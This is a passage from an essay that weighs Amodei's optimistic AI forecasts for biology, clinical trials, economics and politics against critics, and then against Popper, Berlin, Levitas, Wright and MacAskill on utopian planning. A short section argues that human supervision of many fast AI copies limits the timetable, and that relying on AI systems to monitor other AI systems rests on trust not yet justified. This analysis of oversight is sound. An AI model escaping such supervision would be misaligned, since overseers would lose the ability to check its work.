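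Niko McCarty of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, replied directly to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty accepts Amodei's list of obstacles but thinks Amodei passes too quickly over the tools that would remove them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is the best-studied microbe in the world, but biologists still don't know what hundreds of its genes do. They also can't reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to try it.

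Amodei anticipated some of this. Biologists often tell him that AI can analyse their data but can't produce more of it. He answers that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI, and that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges his forecast by today's drug-design software, but it doesn't make the experiments cheap. McCarty reports that synthesising a single human gene costs several hundred dollars, and that the price of DNA hasn't fallen since 2020. A million virtual biologists each ordering one gene a day would spend several hundred million dollars a day.

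Automating laboratory work with robots is a further difficulty. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't have been there. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research because it requires so many small decisions based on faint signals.

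Amodei cites AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can beat decades of human effort in biology. Transformer gives reasons to think it was an unusually easy case. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge, tidy collection that scientists had built over about 50 years. Its developers knew exactly what form the answer should take, and biologists already had ways to check it. Cancer, by contrast, covers more than 200 diseases, and no comparable collection exists for them. Researchers can't continuously observe a tumour's cells as they evolve inside a patient, because measuring a cell's contents kills it.

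In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that complexity, poor data and incentives all hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. But Javorsky also believes that AI could revolutionise medicine if people build it the right way, according to the introduction to an interview about the same work, the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. None of these specialists argues that intelligence adds little. McCarty used Amodei's essay to call for faster-growing microbes and cheaper DNA, which is roughly what Amodei hoped experts would do with it.

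### How short a clinical trial can be

New drugs also have to pass trials in people. Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because the drugs are weak. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether patients are better off. Regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year for each drug.

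Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make clinical trials more abundant, disputed Amodei's prediction of one-year trials after he repeated it in a later interview. Her *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) separates a trial's chance of success from the time it takes. For example, final-stage trials for osteoporosis, which weakens bones mostly in older women, usually succeed but take years. The rat model of the disease is so good that 83.7% of these trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

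The example shows that a *likely* success can still take years to prove. But Amodei's argument in 2024 was about drugs with large effects, and those are a different matter. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the share of untreated patients who have a fracture, p₂ is the share of treated patients who do, and 7.84 reflects the usual standards of proof. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 2% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. A drug that halves this needs about 2,300 patients in each group. A drug that prevents nine fractures in ten needs only about 520. Or the company could keep all 2,300 and finish in about eight months, if fractures happen at a steady rate and the drug works from the first day.

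So Amodei is right that a very good drug can be shown to work sooner, and Teslo's 83.7% doesn't count against this, since it measures how often drugs pass, not how well they work. But eight months is too short to learn whether a drug causes harm in its fourth year. Trials also take longer for some diseases than for others. In a pandemic, infections are common enough for a vaccine trial to produce results quickly. For ageing, results could take decades, and Amodei admits in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it.

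Long trials also discourage investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of blood cancers, where American regulators usually accept an early biological marker as evidence that a drug works. These cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, for which regulators accept such markers only about half the time. Even if AI produces good drug candidates for every disease, companies may still favour the ones they can test quickly.

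By June 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on reform. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and that without changes AI will overload that system. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computed comparison groups in place of some patients. This makes the timetable depend on governments, the obstacle Cowen thought Amodei had underrated.

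Teslo wants a different kind of reform, which would speed up early trials so that *more* of them can be run, because AI can't learn how drugs behave in people without data from people. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials and merely notify the regulator, and people in the industry say this gets drugs to the first volunteers about twice as fast as in the United States. Transformer notes that AI could help find biological markers that shorten trials, but the data needed to find them must come from trials run at today's speed.

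Hurrying carries some risk. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, predicts that companies will use faster discovery to argue for accepting weaker evidence, and in some cases for skipping traditional tests of whether a drug works. AI may also help with the trials themselves. Perrigo's *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (2026) reports on Formation Bio, a company that uses it this way. So a year per drug seems possible for some diseases, but Amodei has not shown that it would be typical.

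### Where the argument thins out

For mental illness, Amodei mostly reuses his argument from biology. He expects progress from new drugs, tools that measure and adjust individual brain cells, ideas from AI research, and better therapy, including an AI coach. There is some evidence that AI research can contribute ideas, since researchers found a mechanism in artificial neural networks that others later found in mouse brains. He infers from these four routes that science would have cured or prevented most mental illness within a century without AI, so AI could do it in five to ten years.

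He has no trend to extend here, as he did with cancer's falling death rate, so his prediction depends almost entirely on the claim that a cure was a century away. If it was three centuries away, a cure would take thirty years with the same tenfold speed-up. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He also goes beyond illness to describe a world where people can choose to be less irritable or have more moments of awe and joy, but he offers little reason to think this is close except that people sometimes have such moments already.

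He is less confident about poor countries. He is most hopeful about their health, because campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio, and some inventions would make distribution easier. A one-dose vaccine is simpler to deliver than a treatment for every new infection, and a genetic change that wipes out malarial mosquitoes would need only a few central actions.

Amodei's precedent for very fast growth is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year late in the twentieth century. In his account, good planners achieved this with a few policies, above all promoting exports, and "AI finance ministers" might do as well or better. But those countries grew by exporting goods made by low-wage workers. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns that automation in rich countries could prevent poor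 countries from growing this way. Amodei mentions the problem and leaves it to economists and policymakers.

The same report gives an optimistic account of what AI could do about tropical diseases, which make up about 12% of the world's disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending. It expresses much less confidence that better health leads to growth. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it made whole economies more productive is much weaker. A technology can spread quickly, as mobile phones did, and help people a great deal without making their country rich.

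Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think Amodei has the wrong source of growth. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they object that he relies on research and better economic policy, and never clearly argues for fast growth from AI doing ordinary jobs across the economy. Research has accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, according to a summary of their case in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* Growth from broad automation could be very fast. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a model on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes about 18% a year once an economy is fully automated. With growth that fast, Amodei's hopes for output would look less extravagant, but who owns the machines would become a more urgent question.

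The framework fits politics worst because a dictator, unlike a cancer, can hire scientists. If both sides of a conflict get the same AI, both become more capable, but neither necessarily gains an advantage. So Amodei has to assume that democracies get ahead first, and then he argues that freedom would gradually spread. He thinks healthier and better-educated people tend to want more say in how they live, and that free information weakens dictators. He imagines everyone carrying an AI that no government can block and that is as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

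His argument depends mostly on that last condition, and he doesn't explain how engineers would meet it. His other reasons resemble predictions that he has just listed as failures. American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, and many people expected the internet to favour democracy. He may still be right that wealth and freedom are linked, but he himself calls the link very loose. His ideas for improving existing democracies are more modest, such as AI that helps judges to be consistent or tells people which benefits they are entitled to. Someone could at least try these in one court or one welfare office.

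Rethink Priorities shares the fear in Amodei's later risk essay that ordinary people will lose influence once the economy no longer depends on them. It adds that cheap surveillance may make it easier for a government to suppress complaints than to address them.

Amodei argues that in the short term, people will do the work AI can't. If AI does 90% of a job, a person who does only the remaining 10% can get through ten times as much and may earn more. But everyone will stay employed only if customers want ten times as much of the product or people find other work. He isn't very worried about people losing a sense of meaning, since they already enjoy swimming and video games without being the best at them or getting paid. He thinks it's harder to work out how people will get an income, and he offers only a few possible arrangements.

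Amodei's worry about jobs is better known than this optimism. A chart from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, places him among "the alarmed", who expect AI to do many tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that enough new jobs will follow. In June 2026 he filled part of the gap by proposing insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and, if job losses prove permanent, income support that could be funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

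### The assumption that AI is under control

All of this assumes that AI does what people want. Amodei writes that an AI that shares human values would not break laws or harm people to speed up a cure, and that with any other kind of AI "we're back to talking about risks". In his January 2026 essay, he described his earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers.

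Amodei's account is legitimate as a picture of what happens if everything goes right, and pointing out that something may go wrong doesn't refute it. But the condition also affects the timetable. Suppose a million copies work at 50 times human speed, and one person can check ten hours' worth of their work in an hour. Then checking everything would take five million people. If people check only a sample, or let other AI systems do the checking, they have to trust those systems, and safety researchers have yet to justify that trust. None of Amodei's five limits covers the time people would need for supervision. If people insist on a lot of supervision, the century of progress in biology will take longer than he says, even if nothing goes wrong.

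### What *Positive visions for AI* adds

Rudolf and Florence discuss risks and benefits in the same essay. They worry, for instance, that AI companions could replace friends and partners, and that people could stop having children. They also look for benefits where Amodei hardly looks.

Rudolf and Florence's most distinctive idea is that AI will make it much easier for people to reach agreements. Job seekers can't read every advertisement and employers can't consider every candidate, but an AI acting for each side could search them all and negotiate the details. Google, Uber and Amazon already make much of their money by matching people with what they want, so they expect easier matching to be worth at least as much as those companies. They also hope it would make society less rigid. Large organisations sort people into departments and job titles partly because no manager can know thousands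 of colleagues well. If an AI could keep track of what each person is good at, people could be more unusual and still find a place.

They extend this to war. Two countries often fight because they disagree about who would win. AI could simulate the war's likely outcome and look for a deal that both prefer to fighting. They say this requires easy negotiation, good simulation and a way to enforce the agreement. It also requires honest information, which may be harder to get. A country with a secret weapon would have to reveal it to make the simulation accurate, and might then lose its advantage. The scheme looks more promising for job seekers than for countries considering war.

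Rudolf and Florence also hope that everybody could share the benefits of being clever. A person who makes poor decisions could consult an AI adviser as good as a president's. They report that one-to-one human tutoring raises results by two standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil above roughly 98% of the class. They say it would be a big deal if AI tutors did as well, which is a reason to test AI tutors but not evidence that they work.

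Rudolf and Florence also describe a change in what drives progress. For the past few centuries, more people produced more ideas, ideas produced wealth and food, and food supported more people. That loop is failing because richer societies no longer have more children. AI could start a new one, in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AI systems, and these produce more ideas and more wealth. Because this loop doesn't include people, it could in principle run without feeding anybody, whereas the old one depended on people and so could hardly leave them hungry for long. They acknowledge this, and their hope is conditional on the loop continuing to benefit humans.

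To show that people could live well without having to work, they look at groups that already have: the French bourgeoisie with their salons, the Victorian upper class, successful startup founders in San Francisco, and visitors to Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert. These examples are more concrete than anything Amodei offers on this question, though they admit that rich and idle people can make one another miserable by competing for status. But the Victorian upper class had servants, and people at Burning Man bring supplies that others made and go home after a week. These groups also enjoyed being much better off than most people around them, which can't be true of everyone. Pensioners in a country with generous pensions might be a better comparison.

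## The case against designing an ideal society

Rudolf and Florence offer salons and festivals as hints of how people might live, and nobody has to copy them. Other writers have wanted to settle what the best society is and then build it. The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin made the best-known arguments against doing so, both with Nazism and Soviet communism in mind. Popper worried mainly about what happens when people disagree over the ideal, while Berlin thought the ideal would fail even if everyone agreed.

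### Popper on choosing an aim

Popper attacked utopian planning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and again in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture in Brussels. In the lecture he traces utopianism to an argument that many people accept without realising where it leads. An action is rational if it is a good way to reach some end, so a government that wants to act rationally has to know what end it is pursuing. It should therefore first work out what the ideal state would be like, then plan a route to it, and judge every policy by whether it follows the route.

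Popper objects that science can't determine what kind of society to aim for. No amount of physics can settle whether a scientist should build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb. Argument can help people choose, and he insists it isn't a waste of time, but it can't force anyone to agree. A quarrel between groups with different ideal states in mind is therefore partly like a quarrel between religions.

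This disagreement is harmful because both groups want to act, and each believes that nobody can govern rationally until the aim is fixed. Each therefore has to convert the other or crush it. The aim also has to stay fixed for a long time. If a government spends twenty years moving people out of cities and into self-sufficient villages, and their children then decide they would rather live in cities, the work has taken the country further from what its people want. The planners can rule this out only by stopping people from changing their minds, so Popper expects them to turn to propaganda, censorship and the destruction of all opposition.

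The weak point in Popper's argument is the word "only", because a government could also admit that people want something else and change course, even if some villages were wasted. The argument is strong against planners who would rather silence people than revise the plan, and there have been many of them, but it is much weaker against someone who is willing to revise their ideal.

### What planners don't know

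The philosopher Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, reconstructs three practical objections from Popper's 1945 book. First, rebuilding a society causes many people trouble for years, so the planners need enough power to override complaints. Second, the work outlasts any one leader, and the next leader may prefer a different blueprint and undo what the last one did. Alexander compares the work to London's Elizabeth line, a single 42-kilometre railway first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. Third, nobody can predict the effects of such sweeping changes. Popper wrote that the sociological knowledge needed was "simply non-existent".

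The power that planners need to redesign a society makes their lack of knowledge worse. If they silence complaints about demolished houses, they also stop hearing that the new houses leak. If they change schools, wages and housing in the same year, they will struggle to tell which change did the damage. Popper preferred separate blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. A government that changes only its unemployment insurance can see the effects and reverse the change, and the rest of society remains intact if the reform fails.

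Alexander notices a gap in Popper's argument. Popper says that planners *cannot* have the knowledge they need, but his only reason is that nobody has had enough practice at planning whole societies, so more practice might solve the problem. Alexander answers that the Soviet Union got a great deal of practice and still failed. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers made the other 200 anyway. Officials judged furniture makers by how much raw material they used, so sofas got bigger, and chandeliers became so heavy that they were in danger of tearing out of the ceiling.

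Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might avoid some of the Soviet planners' mistakes. A good enough system might notice the coffin surplus within an hour, for example. But even a very intelligent planner would have to learn how people behave under institutions that nobody has tried, and some of that would take years, as it does with new drugs. Popper's point about ends would also still apply. A superintelligence might know how to bring about any society one could name, but in his view it would still have no scientific proof of which to choose.

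Alexander himself disagrees with Popper about the size of reforms. Suppose the residents of a town rate life there at 50 out of 100. If the council builds a railway and does nothing else, the trains run empty, taxes go up and the rating falls to 45. If it allows thousands of new flats without a railway, the roads jam and the rating falls to 40. If it does both, the new residents fill the trains and the rating rises to 80. A council that tries one reform at a time and keeps only those that help will reject both, and the town's rating will stay at 50.

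Alexander borrows an image from evolutionary biology to describe this. The town has climbed a low hill and can't reach a higher one without first going down. Alexander therefore recommends tackling connected problems together, as Franklin Roosevelt did in the New Deal and Clement Attlee's government did in Britain after the Second World War. Both had a picture of the society they wanted, but neither planned every detail or tried to rebuild everything.

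The council has to believe in the 80 before anyone has seen it, which is a good reason to describe the finished town. But Popper feared relying on such a belief, because residents put up with the building work now for a benefit that may never come. Voters' power to stop the experiment seems to make the difference in Alexander's cases. British voters removed Attlee in 1951 but kept his National Health Service.

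### Berlin on goods that conflict

Berlin made his argument in an address, *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, which The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. He thought most Western thinkers since Plato had believed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Machiavelli made him doubt that they are compatible. Machiavelli wanted a republic like ancient Rome, which needs proud and forceful citizens, and he remarked that people who live by Christian humility will get trampled trying to build one. He didn't condemn humility, but he thought nobody could combine it with the qualities such a republic needs.

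Berlin came to see such conflicts everywhere. On liberty and equality, he wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". A judge who gives every offender exactly the deserved sentence can't also be merciful. Spontaneity is incompatible with the careful planning that a society's welfare may depend on. Berlin denied that this makes values a matter of taste, like preferring coffee to champagne. People can understand and admire ways of life they don't share, even though they can't live all of them at once.

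Berlin argues that a perfect society is incoherent, which is a stronger claim than saying that people will never reach it. In a world where justice and mercy never conflicted, he says, those words would no longer mean what they mean to us.

That seems right about justice and mercy, but not about every conflict Berlin mentions. One is an artist whose devotion to a masterpiece leaves the family in misery and squalor. Part of this conflict comes from poverty, because a rich enough society could feed and house the family, though it could not give the children back the time their parent spent painting. A positive vision of AI can fairly claim to remove losses caused by poverty, but Berlin's argument is about losses like the children's, which wealth can't make up for.

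He also objected, more practically, that solving a problem puts people in a new situation with new problems, which nobody foresaw. Children get the freedom and comfort that their grandparents longed for, forget the old troubles, and face difficulties that the solutions created. So there is no final state to aim for. He thought believing in one was also dangerous, because no sacrifice seems too great if it will make mankind happy forever. He attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, who killed people for the sake of a happiness that never arrived.

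### Describing an ideal and imposing one

Neither Popper nor Berlin wanted to ban utopian books. Popper wrote that "I do not criticize political ideals as such", and pointed out that people had once declared civil peace impossible without tyranny. Berlin thought nothing expands the imagination as well as utopias do, but that "as guides to conduct they can prove literally fatal".

But Popper objects to more than force. He tells readers who feel inspired by a vision that they have no duty to work for it or to show others its beauty. He worries that dreams of a perfect world distract people from those who are suffering now. He also says that people can discuss evils, which they know from experience, but can only proclaim ideals. That last claim is too strong, because readers of *Walden Two* can discuss whether communities should raise children together, and Popper himself spends much of the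 lecture arguing about ends.

His line between removing evils and building goods is also blurry. He recommends a guaranteed minimum income as a direct way to fight poverty, but AI executives and their critics often include one in their visions of a good future. A vision in which nobody dies of tuberculosis is both a description of an ideal and a campaign against a concrete evil. MacAskill proposes describing only good conditions and leaving the end state open, which is one attempt to keep an aim without planning a whole society.

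Berlin's argument does count against some descriptions, even if nobody tries to carry them out. A society with complete freedom, complete equality, deep traditions and constant novelty could not exist. If the people in a vision seem to have given up nothing, the author has probably left something out. This may be part of why Karnofsky's readers kept sensing that something was missing from the utopias he showed them.

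AI raises a further difficulty that neither philosopher considered. Popper's planners need police because people resist the plan, but a company that releases a technology which transforms work, schools and war within ten years may need no police and have no plan for society. The change would be just as sweeping, and people would have just as little experience to judge it by. Even without a tyrant, society can lose the chance to learn from its mistakes because events move too quickly. In that case, a detailed description of where things are heading would help, since people could argue about it beforehand.

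### Plans to prevent catastrophe

Popper told reformers to pick the most urgent evil and try patiently to persuade others that they can get rid of it. Threat analysts seem to be doing this, but Popper thought people could agree about evils such as unemployment because they had lived through them or met others who had. Nobody has experienced AI destroying humanity, and experts disagree about whether it could. In this respect extinction is closer to what Popper called an ideal, because people know it only through argument and imagination.

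It also resembles Berlin's final solution in that almost any sacrifice can look justified for its sake. One example is the kind of calculation that compares cancer deaths with the risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, a plan that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. By that arithmetic alone, the plan would be worth carrying out even if it killed 80 million people. Anyone who also counts future generations can justify far more deaths. Popper's rule against weighing one person's misery against another's happiness wouldn't exclude this calculation, because it compares deaths with deaths.

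Berlin accepted that desperate situations may require drastic action, even wars and revolutions, but he said that the results are seldom what people expect, and that certainty about them always leads to avoidable suffering. He was objecting to overconfidence, and people can be as overconfident about preventing a disaster as about creating a paradise.

Piecemeal engineering also has trouble with catastrophic risks, because it relies on people surviving their mistakes. If Yampolskiy is right that an existential risk allows no second chance, nobody can learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error. But people can still use trial and error on the safeguards. A government can require firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA, then place test orders, see which ones get through and tighten the rule. A permanent world authority with the power to inspect every computer would be much harder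 to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* falls between the two. Its delay from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, so it faces Popper's problem of keeping an aim fixed while people change their minds. Popper wouldn't have objected to the treaty itself, since he thought an international court and police force might well suppress aggression between states. His argument is a reason to include review dates and a way out in the treaty.

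### Utopias with faults in them

Many people who study utopias, including the literary scholar Tom Moylan, agree with Popper about blueprints but think he misunderstood what utopias are for. In the 1970s, novelists such as Ursula Le Guin, Marge Piercy, Joanna Russ and Samuel Delany wrote what Moylan calls critical utopias, which present a better society along with its flaws and conflicts. In *The Locus of Hope; Utopia Versus Ideology*, Moylan (1982) argues that readers are mistaken to judge such books by whether anyone could build the societies they describe. He values the books for imagining something other than the present, and thinks their unresolved problems are part of what makes them useful.

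Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) is a good example. Anarchists have settled a dry moon, where they live without property or government and share what they have, even in a famine. But the hero, a physicist, finds that a jealous senior colleague can block his work, and that even without laws, neighbours can punish an unusual person with their disapproval. He leaves for the rich capitalist planet nearby and finds worse problems there, and Le Guin doesn't tell the reader how to fix the society he left.

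A book like this largely escapes Berlin's objection, because it shows what the people have given up. But an author chooses which faults to show, and could admit to a few charming ones and hide the rest. A novel can also be honest about envy without showing that a society without government could feed itself. That omission matters to anyone who wants to know whether a vision could come true, though Moylan would say that this was never the point.

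The sociologist Ruth Levitas argues more broadly, in *Where there is no vision, the people perish* (2017), that most utopias are hypotheses their authors offer for other people to criticise. She expects every utopia to fail in some way and considers this a strength of the method, since nobody should want to carry out one person's vision whole. Her book *Utopia as Method* (2013) divides the method into three modes. A promise that AI will give every child an excellent private tutor can illustrate all three.

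The *archaeological* mode means uncovering the good society that a policy or slogan assumes. Levitas does this with the hopes of Brexit voters, which included a properly funded health service. According to *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, a reader's notes on her book, she finds that the society implied by public support for growth and meritocracy would be neither sustainable nor fair. Someone who examined the promise of AI tutors this way might find a society in which schools exist mainly to raise test scores and children still compete for a few good jobs.

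The *ontological* mode is about what human beings are like and what is good for them. The promise seems to assume that children learn best from a patient adviser that never gets bored. But children also learn at school to wait their turn and to make up after a quarrel, and a perfectly patient tutor may teach both poorly.

The *architectural* mode means describing the alternative itself, including its institutions. For example, children might spend two hours a day with an AI tutor, then build things, put on plays and argue in groups led by human teachers. The city would pay, and parents could see the tutor's records but employers couldn't. This detail gives other people something to object to. Levitas says that utopias provoke responses such as "I don't like that" and "what about…?", and she uses the example of slavery in Thomas More's *Utopia*. In the tutoring example, a parent might ask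 about a teenager who doesn't want their parents to see the records.

Objections of this kind are useful for finding out whether people would like a society and what its author forgot, but less useful for finding out whether it would work. Crow, a sociologist who reviewed the book, reports that Levitas isn't unduly worried if a utopia goes beyond what most people can imagine as feasible. That makes sense if the aim is to loosen people's ideas about the present. But a hypothesis in the ordinary sense must be open to counterevidence, and Levitas says less about where that evidence would come from.

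### Wright's three tests

Another sociologist, Erik Olin Wright, looked for alternatives to capitalism. In *Compass Points* (2006), he proposed testing whether they are desirable, viable and achievable, and he used the same tests in his book *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). An alternative is *desirable* if it fits some stated moral principle. It is *viable* if it would produce the benefits people wanted from it and keep producing them. It is *achievable* if there is some way to get there from here.

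Wright cites the Marxist slogan about giving to each according to need as an ideal that addresses only desirability, with almost no detail on who would do the giving. Central planning was not viable, because its side effects defeated its purpose. The Soviet government did carry it out, which shows that achieving a design doesn't make it viable.

A basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, shows how much viability can depend on circumstances. Wright thought that a generous one might work in a country with a strong work ethic and fail in one without, presumably because too many people would stop working. If AI did most of the work, this would be less of a worry, but the income would depend on the machines' owners continuing to pay for it even though they no longer needed workers. Achievability would then depend on who could pass a basic income law, and whether they could do it while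 workers still had the power to strike.

Wright (2012), in *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, argues for asking whether an institution would work and last before asking whether it could be achieved. He thinks it hopeless to work out which reforms would be achievable in, say, 2040, because too much could happen before then. Unlike physical limits such as the speed of light, which hold whatever anyone believes, the limits on social change can also depend on beliefs, because people are more likely to campaign for an institution if they think it would last.

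Wright was also answering the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the larger a deliberate change to society is, the more unexpected harm it does. Wright disagreed but didn't dismiss him, and responded by studying places where people already live partly by different rules. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, neighbourhood assemblies began debating what the city should spend money on in the early 1990s, and chose delegates to put the budget together. Another of his examples is Wikipedia, which he says no one would have thought possible until it happened.

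This is close to piecemeal engineering, except that Wright wanted reforms that could also serve as parts of a different society. He was willing to support ordinary fixes where nothing better was available. But a reform that works on a small scale is weak evidence that a whole economy could run the same way. Public libraries, for example, lend books according to need and work very well, but they buy those books from publishers who sell them for money. Similarly, a welfare office could try out Amodei's idea of an AI that tells people which benefits they can claim, and learn a lot within a year, but no office can try out an economy in which AI systems hand out everyone's income.

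### Whether abundance would end political conflict

Amodei's hope that a good enough outcome would lead people to put aside their quarrels has much in common with Drexler's Paretopia. Neither of them quite claims that abundance will end political conflict altogether, which is the boldest form of the idea.

Drexler makes a good argument about how to reach abundance. Suppose two groups each have half of an economy worth 100, and AI could raise the total to 1,000 if they cooperate. If they share equally, each group's portion grows tenfold, from 50 to 500. A group that seized everything today would only double its portion, from 50 to 100. Both groups should therefore share if fighting would prevent the growth.

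But once the economy has reached 1,000, a group that seizes everything again doubles its wealth, from 500 to 1,000. Economists often assume that each doubling of income is worth about the same to a person. On that assumption, the temptation to seize everything is as strong as it was in the poor society, and the reason for restraint is gone because the growth has already happened. The argument needs a further assumption, perhaps that people stop caring about more wealth at some point, or that growth continues and always depends on keeping the peace.

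Some people might well stop caring about having more food or rooms, but they are less likely to stop caring about things AI can't make more of, such as a house on a particular lake, first place in a competition or a seat in the government. The most valuable of these would be control over the AI systems, since whoever has it decides what everyone else gets. Amodei raises this danger in his later essay, that citizens lose their influence once the economy can run without them.

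The bold claim also assumes that once there is enough, it will reach everybody. Wright observed that the rich countries could already provide the material conditions for all their people to flourish, yet around 20% of children in the United States, one of the richest societies in history, were growing up below the poverty line. Much of the conflict over this was about who should pay for whom.

Levitas's ontological mode brings out the assumption that people quarrel mainly over material goods. But many of the most bitter disputes in wealthy countries are over abortion, religion, national borders and how to bring up children. AI may add others, such as whether parents may choose their children's genes. Berlin would expect new disputes like this to come with the cures.

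Abundance could still make politics gentler. Somebody who loses a vote on taxes loses less in a society where nobody can go hungry, and Berlin thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. But anyone who expects politics to end has to assume that people already agree on what they want. *Popper's Proposal for Piecemeal Social Engineering* opens with Berlin's remark that if people did agree on ends, only technical questions would remain, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". Even if a machine could predict exactly how many people would choose an assisted death under a new law, and how many of them would have changed their minds within a year, a parliament would still have to decide whether to allow it.

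## The case for describing good conditions instead of an end state

A parliament voting on assisted death will probably decide better if it has honest figures, time to argue and the power to repeal the law later. People who disagree completely about assisted death can agree that these conditions help. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, proposes something similar for society as a whole after superintelligence. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He therefore describes conditions in which people could work it out. He calls a society in those conditions *viatopia*, which he explains as meaning "by way of this place".

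In his Forethought essay, he compares this to advising a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. A good education will help anyway. Likewise, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go.

Popper feared what planners would do to people who disagreed with them. MacAskill distrusts utopias for the simpler reason that people keep getting them wrong. Since Plato's *Republic*, each generation has felt sure it knew what a perfect society looked like, and later generations have found its mistakes obvious. He thinks this record would be bad even without the atrocities, and he expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad later.

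But MacAskill doesn't think piecemeal engineering is enough either, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would have to choose between them. They might speed AI up to cure diseases and make everyone rich as soon as possible, or slow it down to improve security and cooperation first. He worries that people who deal only with urgent evils, such as patients dying now, will grab quick gains at the expense of the long term. They could overlook a bad rule about who may settle other planets because it hurts nobody yet, even if it would matter far more in the end.

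### Ten provisional conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. He lists material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone worse off, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

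MacAskill adds five conditions that would help a society choose well. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and the way people make decisions should help them get as much as possible of what they value. These conditions should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional and offers it as an illustration of a viatopia, not a definition.

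The analogy with Rawls is less neutral than it looks. Wealth is on Rawls's list, and the founder of the monastery may not want any. A monk can solve this by giving the money away, but a society can't refuse technology so easily, because neighbours that accept it may become strong enough to coerce that society. People who hope for a small, slow, rural future have some reason to dislike the first two items on MacAskill's list.

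MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the *long reflection*, a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one of several possible viatopias. He also thinks it unwise to insist that the reflection be long, since superintelligent systems could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that people may have too little time to consider the possible futures. That worry seems reasonable even if the AI systems are fast. If they did a thousand years of moral philosophy over a weekend, people would still need months or years to read, debate and get used to the conclusions, or would have to take them on trust.

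### How good a society has to be to count

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill defines viatopia precisely. He imagines a highly intelligent and well-informed observer ranking all the ways the future could go, from worst to best. The "best feasible outcome" is the one at the 99.99th percentile, so the observer sees only a one in ten thousand chance of anything better. A society is a viatopia if its expected value (the average value of its possible futures, weighted by their probabilities) is at least half the value of that outcome.

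This example uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome is worth 100. The other numbers are invented. A society with a 90% chance of survival, whose survivors would on average reach a future worth 60, has an expected value of 54 and counts as a viatopia. A society with a 99% chance of survival that would settle for a future worth 40 has an expected value of 39.6 and doesn't count.

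So safety alone is not enough. MacAskill's earlier essay series, *Better Futures*, presents work on making the future better as a complement to work on preventing catastrophes such as extinction. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the first essay argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring its survival. In the very safe society above, removing the last 1% of extinction risk adds only 0.4 points, while raising the expected value of its future, if it survives, from 40 to 50 adds 9.9.

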